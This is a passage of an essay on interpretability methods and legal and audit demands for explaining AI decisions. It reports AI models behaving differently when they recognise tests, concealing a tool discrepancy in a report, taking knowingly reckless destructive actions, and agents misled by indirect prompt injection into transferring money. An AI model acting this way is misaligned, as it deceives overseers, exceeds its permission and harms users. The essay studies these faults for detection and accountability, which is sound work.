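Engineers at OpenAI have built the contrast class into a debugging method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave more broadly. OpenAI's earlier method compared the model's features before and after the harmful training, but the features that changed most need not be the ones that cause the bad answers. The new method compares a bad answer with an acceptable one that the same model gave to the same prompt.

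For each feature, it estimates how much less likely an answer would become if the feature returned to its average level:

attribution ≈ −(gradient) × (activation − average activation)

The gradient is the rate at which the penalty −ln p changes as the feature gets stronger, where p is the probability of the answer. Suppose a feature is 2 above its average. If its gradient is −0.5 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, the attributions are 1.0 and −0.2. The difference of 1.2 means removing the feature should reduce the odds of the bad answer against the good one by a factor of about 3.3 (e^1.2). A feature that favours both answers equally has a difference of zero.

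Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over 35 pairs of answers and tested the top 100 features by strengthening or suppressing them. They also tested the 100 features that differed most between the two models, and fewer of those changed the model's behaviour. They repeated the experiment with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first both times, though nobody had predicted that the two faults would share a cause.

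### DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it would judge its research by results on measurable tasks instead of by how completely it had reverse-engineered a network, an approach that is "pragmatic" in the practical sense.

The team gave several reasons, starting with its disappointment at the progress of reverse engineering. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors, and networks often compensated for disabled parts, which made causal tests hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. These newer models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, so researchers could test their methods on real problems. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years.

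It now starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

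The DeepMind team concludes that partial understanding was enough, since the researchers knew very little about how Sonnet recognised a test. It was enough to change the behaviour, but interpreting the 8% requires more understanding, because the subtracted direction might have included something that itself caused misbehaviour. The team doubts that this happened but says that researchers have to check for it.

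### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved their reconstruction of activations but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. It learned more when it used the autoencoders for a task that engineers already did another way.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources and in unfamiliar formats. An ordinary linear probe, which draws on the whole activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes built from a few autoencoder features coped less well with unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected them to cope better, because a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Most single features could not fit the training data well, and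 a combination of about 20 did almost perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test data than one trained on the original activations, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that the task needed.

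The autoencoder did help reveal flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. The evidence on steering is more contested. *Methodological disaster zone* cites AxBench, a paper that found simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, and a reply arguing that autoencoders can outperform the baselines.

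Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the engineer already has a concept in mind. This makes sense because an engineer has to supply examples of both the concept and its alternative to train a linear probe. An autoencoder doesn't need these examples, so it can help someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

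### Practical success and relativity to an audience

Success on a task is a standard set by one audience's purpose, and the team openly addresses researchers who share its aim of making advanced AI go well. Using this standard doesn't commit the team to an audience-relative theory, because a follower of Hempel could also choose among correct explanations by how useful they are.

The team also doesn't treat success as enough to make something an explanation. It classifies the work on Sonnet as a use of the model's internals that isn't interpretability, because the aim was to control the model, not to understand it. If anything that served the engineer's purpose counted as an explanation, the subtracted vector would be one.

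The shutdown case fits an audience-relative theory more closely. The researchers accepted "Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions" as a complete answer, although it leaves out how the network weighs one instruction against another. It is complete only relative to their question, which was whether the behaviour was misaligned or had a benign explanation. Van Fraassen's theory describes this practice well, but the practice is also compatible with Salmon's view, since he could call the answer a true part of a longer causal story.

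The team is less sensitive to audiences than van Fraassen in one respect, because it wants to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by how much it helps with tasks. A scientist may want to know which concepts a network uses, whether or not they help anyone detect harmful requests. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the network's own concepts. In that case, a linear probe could outperform even a perfect autoencoder, and the scientist would learn little from the result about the autoencoder's faithfulness. The team partly avoids this problem by accepting almost any falsifiable prediction as a task, which lets scientists set their own tasks.

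### What a task can miss

Engineers can complete a task without understanding why their method works. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares this to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs, which gives no warning of when it will break again. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, likens full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

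The DeepMind team replies that a task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who weren't told the goal tried to discover it. But the team concedes in a footnote that some of the successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated search of the training documents, so even a task designed to require understanding may have a shortcut.

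Gao also denies that the search for full understanding lacks feedback. For example, researchers can replace a network's activations with those their explanation predicts and see whether the network still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, which leaves plenty of room for progress. The Mary and John circuit had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, though in models that it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. One commenter objects that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that a less complete understanding is hard to distinguish from what the pragmatists want. This is a good objection to the word "full", but it doesn't refute Gao's point about debugging, since a debugger helps programmers who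 don't know the whole program.

Another objection is that basic science has benefits that can't be predicted from any task. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, gives the example of Venice's glassmakers, who made lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to improve the spyglass and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, for which they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader commented that Galileo was already deeply engaged with the scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story supports research guided by a scientific question more than aimless curiosity, though the senators would not have set that question.

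The team says that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that some researchers should pursue it, but it thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. It advises researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that can confirm their findings. It acknowledges that one project at Anthropic might have failed under this rule. Researchers there spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that suggested useful tasks. The team attributes such successes to unusually good judgement and early access to new models. Neither side has counted the failures. Galileo's telescope and the Sonnet experiment were both chosen as examples after they had succeeded, so they can't show how researchers should divide their time.

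A proxy can also diverge from its goal. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, considers this the main risk of the new approach, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. The team recommends constantly looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and changing the task when they do. This is sensible, but the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet, so researchers have to judge whether a task still tracks it. Ambitious research has the same problem. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

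### Debugging models before release

Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders to investigate faults in models before releasing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reward increases with the quality of the reconstruction.

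Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, often before anything in the prompt could have suggested it. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples. Retraining the model without these examples would be the most direct test of the explanation. Engineers want this kind of explanation because it identifies data they can correct.

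In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traced the influence of individual features, supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

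The descriptions often include false details about the text the model is reading, so the researchers had good reason to check them. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more reliable than those that don't. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they test by other means. In one test, they edited a description of the model's plan for a poem, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to fit. They then adjusted the model's activations to match the edited description, and the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

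Anthropic also used interpretability in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and the company's analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, ignorance of the rules was not the cause, and restating them may help less than it did with Gemini. The engineers would still have to find out what change would stop the behavior.

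## What the law asks of an explanation

Engineers debugging a model can choose which question to ask about it, but a lender that refuses someone credit has less choice, because the law fixes whom the lender must answer and roughly what kind of reason it must give. Legislators seldom state the contrast class, so courts and regulators have had to supply it.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She tried to find out why, and her case led the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what people can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

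Article 22 of the GDPR, as it stood at the time of the ruling, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

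Dun & Bradstreet had supplied a score, and the phone company had issued the refusal. But the law firm Arthur Cox points out that the same court had already ruled on this arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score, which indicated very good credit, and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court and lost in 2019, when the judges found the information it had given CK inadequate. The Vienna authorities then declined to enforce that ruling, so CK went to court herself. That court's expert thought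 the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company therefore had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system was. The Court held that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal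 data would have changed the result.

The duty to explain can be treated as a why-question. Its topic is the result the system reached about CK, its contrast class is the results the system could have reached instead, its relevance relation admits her personal data and how the company used them, and its audience is CK. The Court made the contrast more specific in her case by requiring the company to explain any actual difference between the profiling behind the refusal and the score it had sent her. So CK could ask why the system had rated her a bad risk rather than the good one that the company's letter implied.

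The formula and CK's data would have given her a derivation of the kind Hempel described, and a description of every step would have come close to Salmon's causal account. The Court held only that neither disclosure would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, which does not reject either theory. Hempel could accept the holding as a rule about communication. Achinstein's distinction between a correct explanation and one that is good for its audience fits the ruling better, because the Court required the explanation both to describe what was "actually applied" and to be intelligible.

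The Court also found several meanings in the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words meaning "useful", the Romanian version uses one meaning "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austrian law could not contain a general rule denying access to protect trade secrets. One credit score may therefore need two explanations, a short one for the customer and a fuller one for the judge who checks it.

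### What would have changed the result

The Court's suggestion about different personal data resembles a proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Legal scholars then disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have individual decisions explained. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued in an earlier paper with Luciano Floridi that it did not. The Court has now called this right "a genuine right to an explanation".

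Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired result. It does this by choosing altered data x′ to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises altered data that miss the desired output, and a larger λ makes this penalty stricter. The second term measures how far the altered data are from the real ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by a measure of how much that factor normally varies.

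Suppose the normal variation is £10,000 for income and 5 years for time at an address. A £5,000 rise in income is then a distance of 0.5, and two more years at the address are a distance of 0.4. If either change would lead to approval, the method selects the two-year wait because its distance is smaller. An applicant who expects a pay rise next month would rather hear about the income. The distance measure therefore partly determines which changes count as relevant, which is the role of van Fraassen's relevance relation, and somebody has to choose the measure with the applicant in mind.

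A counterfactual also benefits companies because it reveals little about the rest of the model. It can help someone contest a decision if it points to a fact the company recorded wrongly. But it doesn't show whether the company was entitled to use that fact, or whether people with low incomes actually fail to repay.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require those reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

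The topic is the refusal, the audience is the applicant, and the relevance relation admits factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. In this respect an American notice can be less useful than the counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested.

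The commentary is unusually explicit about the contrast class. For systems that award points, it accepts two methods of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Some invented scores show that the choice can matter:

| | Income | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
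| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 5 points behind on income and 15 behind on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points behind on income and 10 behind on credit history, so income is the main reason. Both answers are true and the commentary accepts either, but the first is probably more useful to someone who wants to reach the pass mark.

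A neural network doesn't award points for each factor separately. A lender could use SHAP to divide the score among the factors, but would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the duty to algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders can't refuse to give reasons because a model is too complex to explain, and can't tick the nearest item on a standard form if it isn't the real reason. The circulars give the bureau's interpretation of the law, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. Neither exempts algorithms, so the duty would still apply if the circulars were withdrawn.

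### The AI Act's several audiences

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains several duties to explain, mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording of most of the provisions below. The contrasts in the table are inferred from each provision's purpose, because the Act doesn't state them.

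| Provision | Audience | Topic | Contrast | Reasons it admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer, such as a lender that buys a scoring system | The system gave this output | It gave a different one | The system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and any features that help to explain its outputs |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | This output is fit to use | They should override it | The system's capacities and limits, and signs of a malfunction |
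| Article 86 | The person affected | The deployer made this decision | It made a more favourable one | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Regulators and certifying bodies | The system meets the Act's requirements | It falls short of them | The system's general logic, its design and its test results |

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when a human official made the final decision. The right to an explanation doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it. The GDPR will usually cover a fully automated refusal, so Article 86 matters more when a loan officer has considered the score among other factors. The applicant is then entitled to know what part the score played, which the model's circuits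 can't show because it depends on what the officer did.

Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but doesn't mention challenging a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which had campaigned for the right to an explanation, says that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the GDPR as having that purpose, though it could rely there on an express right to contest a decision.

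The documentation duty is much wider. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a provider's technical file to include what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its different parameters, the main design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind those choices. An analyst could learn something about the parameters by studying the network, but would have to get the designers' reasons from another source because the weights do not record them.

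Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 11, 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

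The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The law firm Steptoe notes that duties the amendments don't address keep their original start dates, which for Article 86 was 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Most likely, applicants can't use Article 86 against a lender until December 2027, although the wording could be read differently.

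Some applicants may have to wait even longer. When the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that kept an old scoring system unchanged could apparently avoid Article 86 indefinitely, but its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR.

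### What a circuit leaves open

A circuit could contribute to several of these answers. Under the GDPR, it could help show that the company's explanation describes the procedure it "actually applied", which a language model's own account of its reasoning cannot establish. It could also help an American lender check that the reasons in its letters are the ones that affected the score. In both cases, somebody would have to explain the circuit to the applicant in plain language, since the Court's objection to a description of every step also applies to a list of attention heads. Circuits have a further problem as evidence of a system's "general logic" for Annex IV, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that the statements derived from them often changed with the analyst's settings.

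Other legal questions depend on facts outside the network. Suppose two lenders run the same network on the same application, and both refuse it. The first has the applicant's explicit consent to an automated decision, while the second has neither consent nor any other ground that Article 22 allows. The activations are identical, so any circuit that explains one refusal also explains the other, but only the first lender's decision is lawful.

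Foreseeability works in a similar way. Annex IV requires providers to describe a system's "foreseeable unintended outcomes". Whether an outcome was foreseeable depends on what the provider knew, or should have looked into, before it released the system. If someone had used the model that underestimated the danger of pneumonia in patients with asthma, a circuit found after a patient's death could show how the error arose, but not that the developers should have expected it. To decide that, a court would want to know whether they had consulted a doctor or examined how hospitals treated patients with asthma. A circuit could be evidence of foresight if the developers had already found it and kept it on file.

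A further question is whether an institution was right to rely on the system at all. In *Putting Explainable AI in Context* (2022), Theunissen and Browning argue that doctors need an institutional explanation, which gives them reasons to rely on the system in their own setting. It covers the assumptions the designers made, how they measured accuracy, how the system is meant to function in practice, and who audits it for bias and failures. Theunissen and Browning reject the views that doctors need a separate explanation of every output and that a high accuracy score is enough.

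The topic of an institutional explanation is that the hospital relies on this system, in contrast to using another one or none, and the relevance relation admits facts about testing and supervision. This suits the physician in Nyrup and Robinson's example, who had to decide whether a model developed in Beijing would work for her own patients. CK's complaint, however, is about an individual decision. A company with excellent procedures for testing its scores could still have used the wrong address for her, so an institutional explanation can supplement an account of such a decision but can't replace it.

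### Explanations from an interested party

A company that has to explain a decision often stands to lose if the explanation reveals something unlawful. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this conflict of interest makes standard explanation methods unsuitable for the law's purposes. The methods leave many choices open, such as whom to compare an applicant with, and different choices produce different explanations. Usually no fact about the model makes one of them correct, so the company can pick the one that suits it and the applicant can't show that that explanation is wrong.

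In the invented American scores, for example, a lender that would rather not discuss how it treats people with low incomes could choose the comparison that makes credit history the main reason. The applicant would receive a true and legally acceptable answer but would never learn that the other comparison gave a different one. Counterfactuals give the lender even more choice, because there are usually several ways to reverse a decision.

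This is a strong argument against letting the company's own explanation settle a dispute. It is a weaker argument against explanations in general, because someone other than the company can make the choices. A regulator could require everyone to use the same comparison, and Regulation B comes close by naming two. A court could also let the other side's expert run the model on new cases. The Vienna court's expert wanted something similar, a list of other people's scores that would have let CK check what the company told her. CK had reason to check, because the court saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

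Those scores are other people's personal data, so the Court of Justice ruled that the authority or court must see such material first and balance the interests involved before deciding what to disclose to CK. This protects third parties and lets somebody other than the company compare the explanation with the system. However, a judge who receives a network's weights will need expert help to use them.

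### Whether the network used a protected trait

Internal evidence is most useful for questions about what information the system used. Article 22(4) of the GDPR generally forbids automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as religion or health. The exceptions require the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in both cases suitable safeguards. Whether religion influenced a refusal is partly a question about the computation, so internal evidence could be central here even though it is irrelevant to consent.

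Comparing two applications that differ in one detail can often show whether that detail affects the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues used such pairs to show that adding a sentence about religion could change Claude's decision on a loan. But this test works only if the application mentions religion. Many lenders never ask about it, and their networks may infer it from an address or purchase history. Nobody can then change the applicant's religion while keeping everything else the same. Leaving the question off the form doesn't remove the legal problem, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data which indirectly reveal a protected trait can count as special-category data.

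Imagine two lenders whose neural networks have refused loans to the same people from one district. The first network combines applicants' addresses and purchases into a feature that tracks their likely religion, and this feature lowers their scores. The second lowers their scores because house prices in the district are falling. A table of refusals can't distinguish the networks, because their past decisions are identical. The second lender might still be breaking the law, since discrimination law also covers neutral rules that put a group at a disadvantage without good justification, but it could offer a justification that the first lender couldn't. An analyst who found the religious feature, erased it and saw the refusals turn into approvals would have good evidence that the network was of the first kind.

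Such evidence needs the same precautions as other interpretability evidence. An expert could raise and lower the score by steering along a "religion" direction without proving discrimination, because the direction could be a parasite feature of the kind Sutter and colleagues found. The erasure test needs a comparison with erasing random directions. Proving that a network did not use religion is harder, because the information could be spread across many features and the network might have another route to the same result. Internal evidence is therefore likely to be more useful to an applicant who has found such a feature than to a lender that says none exists.

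A lender also needs to know some applicants' religion to look for the feature. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make this easier by allowing more companies, including those that deploy a system built by someone else, to process special-category data when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias.

Even if an experiment settled one part of the legal question, the court would still have to decide whether an exception applied and whether the safeguards were adequate.

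### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a database, and people check far fewer steps than it takes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old". A customer whose records disappeared might ask why the agent deleted them rather than leaving them alone. Her lawyer would want to know who gave the instruction, who let the agent delete files, and whether anyone had a chance to stop it. They could find all of these answers in a good log of the agent's actions, but none of them in a circuit.

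Logs are also useful when an outsider has manipulated the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, a web page or email that the agent reads contains text that it treats as an instruction. Syed and colleagues cite an older test in which such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Suppose an agent transfers money after reading such an email. If the log contains everything the agent read, an investigator can remove the suspicious sentence and run the agent again, several times if its behaviour varies. If the agent now rarely makes the transfer, the sentence probably caused it. The investigator can obtain this counterfactual explanation without looking inside the network.

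Syed and colleagues list missing audit trails and the inability to identify who is responsible among the main failures of such systems. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers will have to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. Authorities will be able to request these logs. These duties are among those postponed until at least December 2027, and they may not be enough for the rerun described above, because they cover events that matter for identifying risks and monitoring the system, which need not include every word that an agent read.

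A log also has weaknesses. It may include the agent's written reasons for each step, but these may not accurately describe why it acted. If two instructions could each have led to the deletion, the log shows that the agent received both but not which one it acted on. Rerunning the agent without each instruction in turn may not help, because either could be enough by itself. Evidence from inside the model might then be the only way to tell.

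If one of Claude Mythos 5's destructive actions later harmed somebody, a court might find Anthropic's analyses of the model most important as a record of what the company knew and when.

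## What auditors ask of an explanation

A court that used Anthropic's analyses of Claude Mythos 5 would be relying on a company's findings about its own product. Auditors exist to reduce that reliance, so they ask for two things that an engineer or an applicant can often do without. A second competent analyst who examines the same system should reach a compatible answer, and people should be able to believe that answer without trusting the audited party.

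An engineer can test an explanation by using it to fix a fault. If the fix works, it matters little that a colleague would have explained the fault differently. An auditor usually doesn't change the system, so agreement with other analysts may be the only available sign that an explanation reflects the system and not the person who studied it.

### How often circuit analyses agree

Mahale measured how well circuits meet the demand for agreement in a study of two imagined analysts looking for the circuit behind the Mary and John sentence in GPT-2 small. The analysts use the same software but may choose different settings, all taken from published implementations. Mahale crossed seven such choices. A software fault made one of the search objectives crash every time, leaving 15,840 combinations.

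A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement said whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because in the others no circuit met the threshold.

The flip rate is the probability that two combinations, drawn at random, give different statements:

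F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of combinations, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all statements. Suppose ten analysts study a network. Four say "early layers, distributed", three say "late layers, sparse", two say "late layers, moderate" and one says "middle layers, sparse". The sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 20, and N(N − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90. The flip rate is therefore 1 − 20/90, or about 78%.

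Mahale's results were nearly as bad as this invented case. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the behaviour was in the early layers, accounted for only 41.1% of the combinations, and the second most common, that it was in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either one.

One might hope to solve the problem by making every analyst use the same setting for the most troublesome choice. The table shows how often statements still differed when Mahale fixed one choice and let the others vary:

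| Choice that all analysts share | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|
| The metric for judging a circuit | 59.4% |
| How to disable the rest of the network | 70.1% |
| The objective of the search | 70.2% |
| The threshold that sets the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| The corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| The wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. So analysts who agreed on the circuit's size would still have disagreed more than a quarter of the time about which layers mattered most.

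The circuits contain information. At equal sizes, statements that included the size class differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of random connections. Without matching for size, the random circuits misleadingly look more consistent than the real ones, because a large random circuit touches every component and so always produces the same statement.

Mahale also wrote a version of the program for people affected by a decision. Its explanations began with the part of the input that mattered most. In its simplest form, this version could produce only two statements, and these still differed in 39.5% of pairs. Simplifying an explanation for a lay audience therefore reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

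These figures come from a single-author study of one small model on one task. The threshold discarded 52.3% of the combinations, but unevenly across the four metrics. Nearly all of one metric's circuits passed, so that metric supplied about half the results, while 78% of another metric's circuits were discarded. The "analysts" are combinations of settings, all weighted equally. Real analysts would probably cluster around a few popular settings, so 73.2% is not an estimate of how often two real auditors would disagree. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

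### A rule for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a claim about a circuit only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible settings that produce the commonest claim and α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings have to agree. The GPT-2 claims, at 41.1%, fail by a wide margin. The provider would have to declare in advance which settings a competent analyst could defend, citing a source for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into claims. A regulator would not need to decide which settings are correct.

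This rule is easy to apply, but it has two weaknesses. A provider with something to hide could declare a narrow range of settings that happen to give the same result, so someone else should probably choose the range. The rule also favours vague claims. The claim that "the behaviour depends on some of the network's layers" would hold under every setting and pass with a π* of 100%, but it would give an auditor no useful information.

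Passing doesn't rule out frequent disagreement either. If eight of ten analysts agree and the other two share a different view, π* is 80%, but the flip rate is 1 − (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/90, or about 36%.

### Different answers or different questions

A pragmatist would ask whether Mahale's analysts really disagreed. SHAP divided responsibility differently when it compared the invented loan applicant with two different people, and both divisions were correct. Some of Mahale's settings could also have produced different but correct answers.

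Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make this distinction part of their test for explanations. They argue that different methods should give the same explanation of the same decision, and different explanations of different decisions. But they apply the test only to methods with the same explanatory goal. It would make no sense to complain that an account of one prediction fails to match an account of the whole model. In their notation, two methods agree about a case z if

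d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where X and X̂ are the two explanations, φ translates the second into a form comparable with the first, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. Mahale's program for turning circuits into statements does the work of φ. Whether the analysts shared a goal is harder to say.

At least four of the seven choices can change the question, most clearly the metric. One of Mahale's metrics measures how much the model favours "Mary" over "John", while another compares the model's probabilities for all possible next words, so they have different contrast classes. Two others test whether the circuit is necessary for the behaviour and whether it is sufficient, which changes the relevance relation. The search objective, the corrupted prompts and the way of disabling components can also change what the analyst is comparing. Changing the threshold, the wording or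 the sample seems more like pursuing the same question in a different way.

The results partly support this view, since sharing the metric reduced disagreement far more than sharing anything else. The view also helps reconcile the two most common statements, which Mahale says contradict each other. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name. "Early layers" might therefore be a fair answer to a question about detecting the repetition, and "late layers" to one about producing the output.

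But 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when they shared the metric, and 70.9% did when they shared the corrupted prompts. No single difference in the question explains the result. A pragmatist can reply that a question has several parts, and that fixing one leaves the others free to vary. The best test would fix all four choices that affect the question and vary only the other three. None of the figures above comes from such a test, so it is unclear how much of the 73.2% is real disagreement.

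Mahale rules out the possibility that the analysts found one mechanism and described it in different words. If they had, the circuits should have succeeded and failed on the same sentences. The circuits matched on 60% of sentences, which is roughly what chance would produce given how often each was right. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.015. The analysts could still have been answering different questions, since that would lead them to different parts of the network.

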